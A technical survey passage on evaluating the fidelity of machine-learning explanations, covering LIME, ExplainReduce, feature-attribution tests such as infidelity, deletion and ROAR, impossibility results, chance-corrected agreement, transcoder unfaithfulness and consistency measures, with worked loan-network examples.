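Someone who has been refused a loan usually wants to know why they were refused, not how the bank's network treats every applicant. A doctor given a prediction of flu needs to know which symptoms led to it. A local explanation can answer these questions even when the full set of rules would be too long to read. It can also be quick to compute. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, though it took about ten minutes for a large image network.

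A single decision can also reveal a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that was 94% accurate at separating newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. Showing that a model never relies on irrelevant words, however, would require a global explanation.

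They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations were clearly useful, but they were correct about the classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have noticed an incorrect explanation.

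### Covering all the data with a few local models

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users a small, varied selection of LIME explanations to give them a broader view. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) instead groups similar local explanations and reports how many cases each group covers. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) goes further by testing whether a few local models can stand in for the network across a whole dataset.

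ExplainReduce starts with several hundred local models, which can come from LIME, SHAP (a method that gives each feature an attribution score) or other methods. It then builds a small set by repeatedly adding the model that most improves the set. The improvement can be a smaller average error, a larger share of cases that at least one model predicts within a chosen tolerance, or a combination of the two. This procedure is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible improvement for a set of the same size, and in the experiments it came much closer to the optimum.

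Seppäläinen and colleagues define two measures. Let g_i be the local model assigned to case x_i, let f be the original model and let ℓ be a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the squared difference. For n cases,

fidelity = (1/n) × the sum over i of ℓ(g_i(x_i), f(x_i)),

instability = (1/(n × κ)) × the sum over i, and over the κ nearest neighbours x_j of x_i, of ℓ(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)).

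They set κ to 5. Both measures are errors, so lower values are better and a fidelity of 0 means perfect agreement. Instability measures how far off the local model for one case is when it predicts the network's output on similar cases, not how much explanations vary between repeated runs. A LIME explanation doesn't include this information. For example, the tangent at x = 2 has a fidelity of 0 for its own case. If its two nearest neighbours are at 3 and 4, its squared errors there are 0.002 and 0.029, so its instability is about 0.016.

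The experiments covered 12 datasets, and the original model was a neural network for four of them. On most datasets, about five local models matched or beat the fidelity of the full set of 500 on new data. The smaller set can do better because a local model fitted to a single case may pick up noise, while one that works for many cases is more likely to work for new cases.

In one example, four formulas summarised a classifier that predicts whether a particle jet came from a quark or a gluon. The formulas matched physicists' expectations, including that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons.

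The main weakness is in choosing a local model for each case. For the original data, ExplainReduce assigns each case to the model with the smallest error, which requires knowing the network's answer first. The rules for graph classifiers built from local reasons have a similar problem. If the set for the loan network contained just two models, "always approve" and "always refuse", the network's answer for each applicant would match one of them. The set would then have perfect fidelity and full coverage without explaining any of the decisions.

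The results on new data are therefore more informative. For a new case, ExplainReduce finds the most similar case in the original data and uses that case's local model. To predict the network's answer, a user needs the original data as well as the five formulas, because no readable rule determines where each formula applies. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how the cases assigned to one formula are distributed, so those cases may be scattered across the data.

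On the Adult income data, a single global linear formula predicted the original neural network's output on new data better than even the full set of local models did. The local models did better on the data used to build them, where the global formula was within the tolerance for only about 60% of cases. So Ras and colleagues' view that local rules are more faithful than global ones was true here only for those data.

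## Testing the fidelity of feature-importance scores

A LIME formula predicts an output, so we can compare its prediction with the network's. Many popular methods produce only an attribution, which is a set of scores for how much each input feature contributed to an output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the pixels. Scores such as "savings 0.67, income 0.17, clean record 0.17" don't predict an output, so we can't compare them directly with the network's. To test them, we first have to turn them into a claim about how the output changes when the input changes.

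Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the same list of feature-importance scores can be read in several ways. It could be a prediction of how far the output falls when features change, a ranking of the features by importance, or a selection of a few that matter. Each reading leads to a different test, and scores that do well on one test can do badly on another.

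### Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP

A feature's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

Integrated gradients compare the input x with a baseline b, such as an all-black image. The method averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from b to x and multiplies it by the feature's total change:

score of feature j = (x_j − b_j) × average gradient of feature j between b and x.

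SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. Starting from the baseline, it switches the features to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. A feature's score is the average change from switching it, taken over all possible orders. SHAP usually also averages over many baselines taken from the training data.

The scores above are Shapley values for the loan network. They explain the approval of an applicant with savings, an income and a clean record, compared with one who has none of these. The three features can be switched on in six orders. Switching on savings causes the approval in four of them, income in one and the clean record in one, so the scores are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

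Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects what the scores explain. US lenders must give refused applicants the main reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues describe a proposal by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo to choose these reasons by Shapley value. The proposed baseline is the profile of an approved applicant, so the scores explain why the refused applicant did worse than the approved one.

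### Predicted and actual drops in the output

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat the scores as a prediction of how far the output will fall. Their measure is

infidelity = average of (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²,

where φ is the list of scores and I is the change subtracted from the input. The product I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the predicted drop. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). The average runs over a perturbation distribution, the rule by which the test chooses altered inputs.

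For the function f = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient scores are (1, 1). Along the line from the baseline to the input, each gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients give (0.5, 0.5). The Shapley values are also (0.5, 0.5), because whichever feature we switch on second gets all the credit, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders.

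| Change to the input | Actual drop | Gradients: predicted drop | Gradients: squared error | Shapley: predicted drop | Shapley: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Remove both features | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether gradients or Shapley values score better depends on the perturbation distribution. If the test removes both features with probability p and a single feature otherwise, the infidelity is p for gradients and 0.25 × (1 − p) for Shapley values, so gradients do better only when p is below 0.2. If the three possible removals are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.33 for gradients and 0.17 for Shapley values, but scores of (0.67, 0.67), which neither method produces, would reduce it to 0.11.

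Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for some perturbation distribution. Gradients are optimal for tiny changes to one feature, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular mix of removals that favours very small and very large sets of features. If the only change is from the input to the baseline, any complete set of scores is optimal. In the example, a test that always removes both features together would give a perfect result to both (0.5, 0.5) and (100, −99). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, methods built to be complete pass trivially when completeness is the fidelity measure.

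Low infidelity doesn't guarantee that similar inputs get similar scores. Yeh and colleagues measure this separately, as the largest change in the scores between an input and any other input within a small distance of it. They found that averaging the scores over nearby inputs improved both measures in most cases.

### Removing and restoring features in order

Deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking of the features. In the version Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018, the deletion test sets an image's pixels to zero in batches, starting with the highest scores, and records the network's score for the original class. A small area under the curve is good because it means the score fell quickly. The insertion test starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. For this test, a large area is good.

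The two tests can give opposite results even when we know the function exactly. Shanklin and colleagues construct a function of four yes-or-no features that outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table compares three sets of scores for this input. The deletion and insertion areas come from the same function and use a baseline with all features off.

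| Scores | Infidelity, one feature removed | Drop after removing the top two | Drop after keeping only the top two | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 14 | 19 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 19 | 14 | 7.25 | 8.25 |
| Better if | low | high | low | low | high |

A has the best infidelity. Removing C's top two features lowers the output most, and keeping only B's top two lowers it least. The deletion test ranks the explanations A, C, B, and the insertion test ranks them B, C, A. The rankings differ because a feature can matter a lot when all the others are present but do little with only one of them. Removing the first feature lowers the output by 12 points, but the first and second features without the others produce an output of only 1.

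This example has no measurement noise, so a more careful test wouldn't remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose a test according to what the explanation will be used to claim. Their conclusion is convincing for the disagreements in the table, but it does little to help someone who wants to compare methods before knowing how people will use them.

Different explanations can also get nearly the same result on one test. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) explains networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the location that gradients scored highest changed the network's decision in about 47% to 52% of steps. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT came within two percentage points of gradients on average, although the three methods highlighted different kinds of features.

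For language models, some tests remove parts of the text in proportion to the scores. If two methods spread their scores differently, the test removes different amounts of information for each, which can make the comparison unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for the expected loss of information.

### Altered inputs unlike the training data

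A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the images most networks are trained on, so if a network's score for the original class drops sharply, the black patches themselves may be the cause. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) argues that convolutional networks work poorly on such inputs, so deletion and insertion tests fail to capture their true reasoning. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that beat leading methods on existing measures.

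The tests measure how the network responds to a blacked-out photograph, but most users want to know what it relied on in the normal photograph, which may be different. Researchers have three main ways to make the altered inputs more realistic or more familiar to the network.

One way to test feature-importance scores is to retrain the network. In ROAR, a test from 2019, researchers remove the highest-scored pixels from every image and train a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels contained useful information. But the test measures a different network from the one that produced the scores. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. Correct scores would give the first feature all the credit. After its removal, the new network could use the second feature instead, so accuracy wouldn't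 fall and the correct scores would look wrong.

ROAR adapts an older test of global explanations, in which researchers drop one feature from the whole dataset and retrain the model. Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, regards the older test as a controlled experiment, but not ROAR. ROAR removes different pixels from each image, which creates new correlations among the gaps, and the result can depend on the values used to fill them. For example, if the gaps in bird photographs are shaped like birds, the retrained network can learn to recognise birds by the gaps.

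Fine-tuning the existing network takes less compute than training a new one, and doing it on inputs with parts missing teaches the network to handle them. Similarly, the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that the scores predict the effects of a set of changes within some tolerance, and that the model's training covered changes of that kind. This standard is clear for new models, but fine-tuning an existing model to meet it changes the weights, so the result may not hold for the original.

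The last option doesn't change the network and fills the gaps with realistic content, for example from an image-generating model. But realistic content can restore the information the test was supposed to remove. If the test removes a bird's body and the generating model restores it, the output won't fall, however important the body was. Even without a second model, neighbouring pixels can reveal what is missing, so Yeh and colleagues remove whole squares from images instead of scattered pixels.

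### Randomising the network's weights

A heatmap may look convincing only because it traces the outlines of objects in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a test for this, which *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) describes and extends. The test replaces the weights of one layer with random values, leaves the other layers unchanged, and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't reflect what that layer learned.

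Gradients passed the test, as did Grad-CAM, a method that builds heatmaps from a convolutional layer. Two related methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed when the lowest layers had random weights. The result for integrated gradients was unclear because their heatmaps still showed the structure of the image after randomisation but were dissimilar to the originals in numerical comparisons.

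The original test had no fixed threshold for passing. Sriram and Conati count a heatmap as sensitive to a layer if its structural similarity to the original heatmap falls below 0.99, where 1 means identical. This threshold is easy to meet, and they treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A program that used the network's weights to generate random scores would pass easily, because any change to the weights would change the scores.

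*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* instead runs a removal test on networks with trained and random weights. In one network design, altering the highest-scored location changed the decision in 47% of steps with trained weights and in 27% with random weights. In another, the figures were 49% and 12%. The scores are more informative about the trained networks, as they should be. But the 27% in the first design shows that a network that has learned nothing can still have a fairly high rate of changed decisions.

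### Is the explanation wrong, or the network?

Akhavan Rahnama argues that most tests can't separate a fault in the explanation from a fault in the network, which he calls the blame problem. In his example, a network recognises a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, and LIME gives high scores to the bird's body. When the body is hidden, the network still predicts a bird. This counts against LIME, but the network may be giving a confident wrong answer about a picture that no longer shows a bird. He finds the same problem in tests that use synthetic data, random weights or human judges.

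Fidelity includes matching the network's mistakes, so blaming the network for a poor test result is a little misleading. But the result can be ambiguous even when both the network and the scores are correct. In the loan network, savings have by far the highest Shapley value for the applicant with all three facts in their favour, yet removing savings alone changes nothing, because the income and clean record are enough for approval. The network is working as intended, and the scores correctly divide the credit over all the orders in which the facts can be added. The test misses the role of savings because the network has a second route to the same answer.

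Akhavan Rahnama therefore prefers tests on interpretable models, where researchers can read the correct scores from the model. He acknowledges that these tests also have limits.

### When complete scores can't answer the question

Sometimes the scores don't contain the information users want, whichever test is used. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study how a small change in one feature affects the output. Their theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the network just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

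Complete methods can give a feature the same score in two networks that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose the only feature is x, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. Network A outputs x/2. Network B outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both networks. But increasing x from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's. The gradients at the input, 0.5 for A and −1 for B, show this difference.

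Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide which of two behaviours a network has near the input. The theorem states that, for any such rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

where specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity is the same for the second. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee anything better than guessing.

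The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The theorem as stated also doesn't cover the loan network, because its features are all yes-or-no.

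This is a worst-case theorem, like the hardness results for exact explanations, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time for the simple functions a·x^n − x, with a drawn at random.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. One task was to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the other was to detect whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

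The theorem doesn't show that SHAP scores divide the difference from the baseline incorrectly, and a defender could fairly say that they compare an input with a baseline and were never meant to predict small changes. But people use them to predict changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

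They recommend running the network on many altered inputs instead, much as CLEAR does to find the point where a decision flips. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. The method requires a known limit on how fast the network's output can change, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

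### Testing the tests on models with known workings

To find out whether a fidelity test works, researchers need a case where they already know the right explanation, so some create the data themselves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places six kinds of geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and takes each shape's location as the correct heatmap. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contain a lesion in a known place.

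But we can know what is in an image without knowing what a trained network uses to classify it. The study of shapes depends on the assumption that the network uses the shapes. Lago and colleagues avoid this assumption by calling a heatmap's overlap with the lesion "plausibility" and assessing fidelity separately. *XAI-Units* (2025) instead tests attribution methods on handcrafted models, because the scores that are correct for synthetic data may be wrong for an imperfectly trained network.

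Another way to test a fidelity measure is to apply it to a model that people can read. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on two sets of images and applied four fidelity measures to the trees' own explanations. These explanations are correct, so a poor result points to a fault in the measure. Shanklin and colleagues report that the study concluded such measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

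Even when a model's weights can be read directly, it can be unclear which importance scores are correct. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compares an explanation's top features with those that have the largest weights in a logistic regression, a model based on a single weighted sum. Suppose two features have weights of 3 and 2, and an applicant is 0.1 above average on the first and 1 above average on the second. The features then add 0.3 and 2 to this applicant's weighted sum, relative to the average applicant's. SHAP would rank the second feature first and fail the comparison, even though it describes this applicant's result correctly.

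For language models, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to create pairs of explanations, one more faithful than the other, and measures how often each metric ranks the more faithful one higher. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar idea to sparse autoencoders, using a synthetic model with 16,384 known features.

The correct feature-importance scores for an ordinary language model are unknown, so researchers have to compare the scores with the effects of interventions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for 116 sparse-autoencoder features by changing each feature's strength at the last token of the text. The correlation between the sizes of the SHAP scores and the sizes of the effects was 0.26 in a linear setting and 0.28 in a nonlinear one, where integrated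 gradients did equally well. These correlations are statistically significant but weak, and account for less than a tenth of the variation.

The scores did not predict whether a change would raise or lower the output. In the linear setting, SHAP scores had a correlation of −0.05 with the direction of the effect, no better than chance, while the linear model's weights had a correlation of 0.41. This may be because the sign of a SHAP score depends on both the feature's weight and whether the feature is above or below its baseline.

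## How the fidelity measures compare

ECLAIRE's rules matched a network's answers on 94.7% of test cases in one breast-cancer task. A replacement for an 18-layer language model matched the original on about 50% of selected tokens, and LIME averaged 20% on CLEAR's test of flip points. These percentages don't show which explanation is most faithful, because each measures a different kind of match on different inputs.

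| Measure | What it compares | Over which inputs | Average or worst case | Part of the network | What can make the score misleadingly good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a surrogate | class labels | a test set | average | whole network | one very common class; only familiar inputs |
| Layer-level agreement | on/off states of units | a test set, with true activations from the layer before | average | one layer | rarely active units; no errors from earlier layers |
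| Proven bound | labels | every input in a defined set | worst case wherever the proof has a gap | whole network, if it is tiny | nothing; the bound is often far too low |
| Explained variance | activations | a sample of inputs | average | one layer | large variations that are easy to copy |
| Loss recovered | loss on the next token | a sample of text | average | whole model, with a layer replaced | a baseline that badly damages the model |
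| Top-token agreement | most likely next token | selected tokens | average | whole model, with many blocks replaced | easy tokens; error terms |
| Circuit faithfulness | preference for the right answer | prompts for one task | average | whole model, with parts disabled | the choice of ablation; errors that cancel out |
| Counterfactual fidelity | flip points | changes to one feature at a time | share within a tolerance | whole network, near each case | a wide tolerance; fitting to the flip points |
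| Infidelity | predicted and actual drops in the output | altered copies of an input | average | whole network, near one input | altered copies that suit the method |

Apart from the proven bound, these measures are averages or shares of cases, so they can hide a few very bad explanations among many good ones. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around an input together with a simple classifier that imitates the network there. The explanation's local loss is the share of inputs in the region on which the classifier and the network disagree. To keep bad explanations visible, the paper counts the inputs whose local loss is at or above a chosen threshold instead of averaging the loss.

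Suppose one method has a local loss of 5% for every input, and another has a loss of 50% for one input in ten and no loss for the rest. Both average 5%, but with a threshold of 10%, the first method fails on no inputs and the second fails on 10% of them. For a two-class decision, the second method's explanations for those inputs are no better than a coin toss.

### Agreement by chance

If a hidden unit is on for 20 of 1,000 inputs, the rule "never on" agrees with it 98% of the time, although the rule gives no information about when the unit switches on. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

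kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the rule and the unit would match if each were on as often as it is now but independently of the other. For the rule "never on", chance agreement is also 98%, so kappa is 0. The table gives both scores for several rules about this unit.

| Rule | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| never on | 98% | 0 |
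| on for 20 inputs, 10 of them correctly | 98% | 0.49 |
| on for all 20 correct inputs and 20 others | 98% | 0.66 |
| on for 10 of the correct inputs and no others | 99% | 0.66 |

The correction lowers some earlier results considerably. On the MB-HIST breast-cancer data, where 91.3% of patients have the same type of tumour, ECLAIRE's rules had a fidelity of 89.4%. If the rules and the network both predict the common type for 91.3% of patients, kappa is only about 0.33. The correction has much less effect on the final-layer rules for MNIST, whose fidelity of 98.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.93 if each rule and its unit are on for a tenth of the images.

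*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for this kind of weakness. It studied explanations that describe a unit by a concept, such as "pets", and started from labels that show which inputs contain the correct concept. One check randomly removed half of these labels, making the description too narrow. The other added random labels until there were twice as many, making it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

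On real units, plain accuracy fell noticeably in only 24% of cases when labels were missing and 70% when extra labels were added. Most of the failures to fall occurred because the units were rarely active. If a unit is active for one input in 1,000, removing half the labels lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, and Oikarinen and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.1 points.

Five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Intersection over union, for example, copes with rare units because it ignores the many inputs where neither the unit nor the concept is present. It divides the number of inputs where both are present by the number where at least one is. Kappa was not among the 18 measures, but it falls from 1 to 0.66 under each of the last two rules in the table above,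 which correspond to the two checks.

A good measure can still fail if the test inputs are poorly chosen. Some studies of language models take half their test inputs from those that activate a unit most strongly. With this sampling, even correlation failed the check for descriptions that are too broad, because the test includes too few inputs where the concept is present and the unit is off.

Correcting for chance also does not remove the agreement that arises because two models both do the same task well. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 95% of inputs, the two classes are equally common, and the classifiers' errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of inputs and have a kappa of 0.81, although neither was built to explain the other. Testing a surrogate on the network's mistakes, as Gao and colleagues did for J-Miner, helps to separate fidelity from this shared accuracy.

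### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) discusses experiments in which Friedman and colleagues simplified the internal representations of transformers. One simplification kept only the top principal components of the numbers that determine attention, which are the directions in which those numbers vary most. The simplified model could be accurate on inputs like its training data but fail on harder test sets.

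In some cases the original model worked on new kinds of input and the simplified one didn't, while in others the simplified model did better. Both count against fidelity, since someone using the simplified model to predict the original's behavior would be wrong either way.

The 2024 paper suggests a reason for these gaps. Features that are easy to compute can account for more of the variation in a network's activity, so a simplification that keeps the largest variations may lose the harder features. In one small network, two principal components were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept.

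Ordinary test data could easily hide such a loss. Suppose the hard feature determines a two-class answer on 2% of test inputs, and the simplified network guesses on those. Its fidelity is then about 99% on this test set, but only about 50% on a harder one where that feature determines every answer.

The same applies to rules and other surrogates. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives the example of an animal recogniser, for which an explanation that ignores marsupials might be reasonable in North America but not in Australia.

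Reporting a separate fidelity score for each kind of input makes it easier to calculate fidelity for a different mix of inputs. The rule "approve if the applicant has savings" fails for only one kind of applicant, so a bank that knows how common that kind is among its customers can work out the rule's fidelity for them. But reweighting the scores can't account for a kind of input that the test left out.

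### The same answers by a different route

The one-sentence explanation of the loan network fits a second network equally well. In the second network, one hidden unit detects savings and the other detects an income together with a clean record. We can tell the networks apart by testing the rules for the original hidden units, "income or savings" and "savings or a clean record", on the second network's units. However we pair the rules with the units, one rule is right for six of the eight applicants and the other for only four.

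An explanation can match a network at every layer and still compute the result differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* illustrates this with a hand-built network that takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible mismatches within the pairs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results.

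A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs without activating any second-layer features. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the second layer's output directly. The original network, however, needs the second step, because cutting the interaction between its layers breaks the computation.

There are signs of the same shortcut in real language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the model's true circuits.

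*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) suggests comparing how sensitive each output is to each input. Suppose the transcoder in its absolute-value example has memorised the input (1, 1, 1). If the first number rises slightly, only the first output of the original network changes, but the memorising feature changes all three of the transcoder's outputs.

In Olah's experiment, a memorising feature appeared when the repeated input made up only 5% of the training data. A penalty on differences in sensitivity removed it. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that matching sensitivities perfectly is the right goal for real networks, where superposition blurs them.

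People disagree about whether an explanation that matches a network's outputs must also compute them the same way. In the discussion of the cross-layer transcoder study, one reader suggested that faithfulness is about how well an explanation holds up on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still be different methods. The reader didn't dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. That standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict outputs, but someone who wants to know whether a model works through a calculation or recalls a memorised answer needs tests that intervene inside the network.

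### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures that put many local and global explanations on the same scale. Let f(x) be the network's prediction for an input x. Then

consistency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random input x′ with the same explanation as x,

sufficiency at x = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for a random input x′ to which the explanation of x applies.

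Suppose a classifier labels a landscape "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency covers the other images given this explanation, while sufficiency covers every image that contains a zebra, including one explained by "contains a baobab tree". Averaging either measure over all inputs gives a global score.

In the loan network, suppose the explanation is "has savings" for the four applicants with savings, "has an income and a clean record" for the other approved applicant, and "has no savings" for the three refused applicants. Applicants with the same explanation always get the same decision, so consistency is 1. But "has no savings" also applies to the approved applicant without savings, so sufficiency is 0.75 for each refused applicant and 1 for everyone else, an average of 0.91.

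For a decision tree, the explanation of an input is the path to its leaf, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. The rule "approve if the applicant has savings" is a tree with two leaves. Everyone in the savings leaf is approved, so consistency there is 1. In the other leaf, consistency is 0.75 for the three refused applicants and 0.25 for the approved one. The average over all applicants is 0.81, which is lower than the rule's ordinary fidelity of 0.875.

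The two figures differ because consistency compares pairs of inputs. They are still closely related. Let C be the consistency and F the fidelity of a surrogate that predicts the network's most common answer for each explanation. A result from Dasgupta and colleagues implies that

C ≤ F ≤ (1 + C)/2.

For the savings rule, this formula puts fidelity between 81% and 91%. It also converts a local method's consistency into a range that we can compare with a global rule set's fidelity. For anchors, global sufficiency is their average precision.

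High consistency only weakly guarantees that an explanation gives each feature the right credit. SHAP has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the output minus a constant, so the prediction can always be recovered from them, even if the credit is divided wrongly. LIME can fail even the consistency test. In one example, it gave two inputs with different labels the same explanation, with an importance of 0.44 for the second feature and none for the first.

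Consistency also needs a correction for chance. If a network predicts one of two classes for 80% of inputs, an empty explanation that is the same for every input still has a consistency of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The ranking of methods can also change with the data. Dasgupta and colleagues split an income dataset into two populations with different proportions of high earners. For a model built from decision trees, anchors had the highest consistency in one population (0.93), and a rounded version of SHAP had the highest in the other (0.89).

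### When sampling cannot verify an explanation

To estimate consistency from a sample, we need at least two inputs with the same explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues tested an explainer that highlights every word of a film review. Its true consistency is 1, because reviews with the same words get the same prediction. But every review in the samples of 1,000 had a different explanation, so there was nothing to compare and the estimate was 0. The estimate was 0.69 for highlighting the most heavily weighted word and 0.37 for highlighting the first word.

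A better formula for the estimate can't solve this problem. Suppose a network approves half of an unlimited set of inputs. Explainer A gives every input its own explanation, so its consistency is 1. Explainer B pairs each approved input with a refused one and gives both the same explanation, so its consistency is 0.5. Unless a sample contains both members of a pair, all its explanations will be different with either explainer. With 100 yes-or-no features and equally likely inputs, a random sample of a million has less than one chance in a billion billion of containing a pair.

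Verification is easier when there are fewer distinct explanations. Even so, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples before its estimated consistency reached 0.9, although its true consistency was 1.

Grouping similar explanations can also help, but the result depends on how they are grouped. On the income data, the estimated consistency of SHAP was 0.02 with the original scores, 0.11 with scores rounded to two decimal places, 0.95 with scores rounded to one, and 0.68 with only the sign of each score. These versions are effectively different explanations, so a good result for rounded scores doesn't verify the originals.

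Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg find a similar obstacle for explanations that apply to a region. An auditor needs several inputs inside a region to check its explanation, but when the data has many features, a region often contains only a tiny fraction of the inputs. For example, a region that covers half the range of each of 50 independent, evenly spread features contains about one input in a million billion.

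Both obstacles apply to an auditor who sees only a random sample of inputs with their predictions and explanations. An auditor who can choose inputs and run the network on them can generate cases inside the region, though these may not resemble real data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't verify such explanations by pooling what they have received, and that an independent auditor would need more access to the model.

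### Comparing local and global figures

A local fidelity score and a global one are comparable if both explanations predict the same quantity on the same inputs, and the inputs are weighted the same way. In the loan example, the global rule "approve if the applicant has savings" is wrong only about the applicant who has an income and a clean record but no savings. LIME's formula for that applicant is wrong only about the applicant who has savings but no income or clean record. If all eight applicants count equally, both explanations have a fidelity of 87.5%.

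With LIME's weights, which halve for each fact on which an applicant differs from the one being explained, the formula scores 96.3% and the rule 70.4%. Both comparisons are fair, but equal weights measure how well each explanation describes the network overall, while LIME's weights measure how well it describes decisions about similar applicants.

The measures also differ in coverage. An anchor with 97% precision may apply to only 15% of cases, so its precision isn't comparable with a rule set's 92% fidelity on all cases. We could instead test the rule set on the same 15%, or build anchors for a random sample of inputs and compare their average sufficiency with the rule set's.

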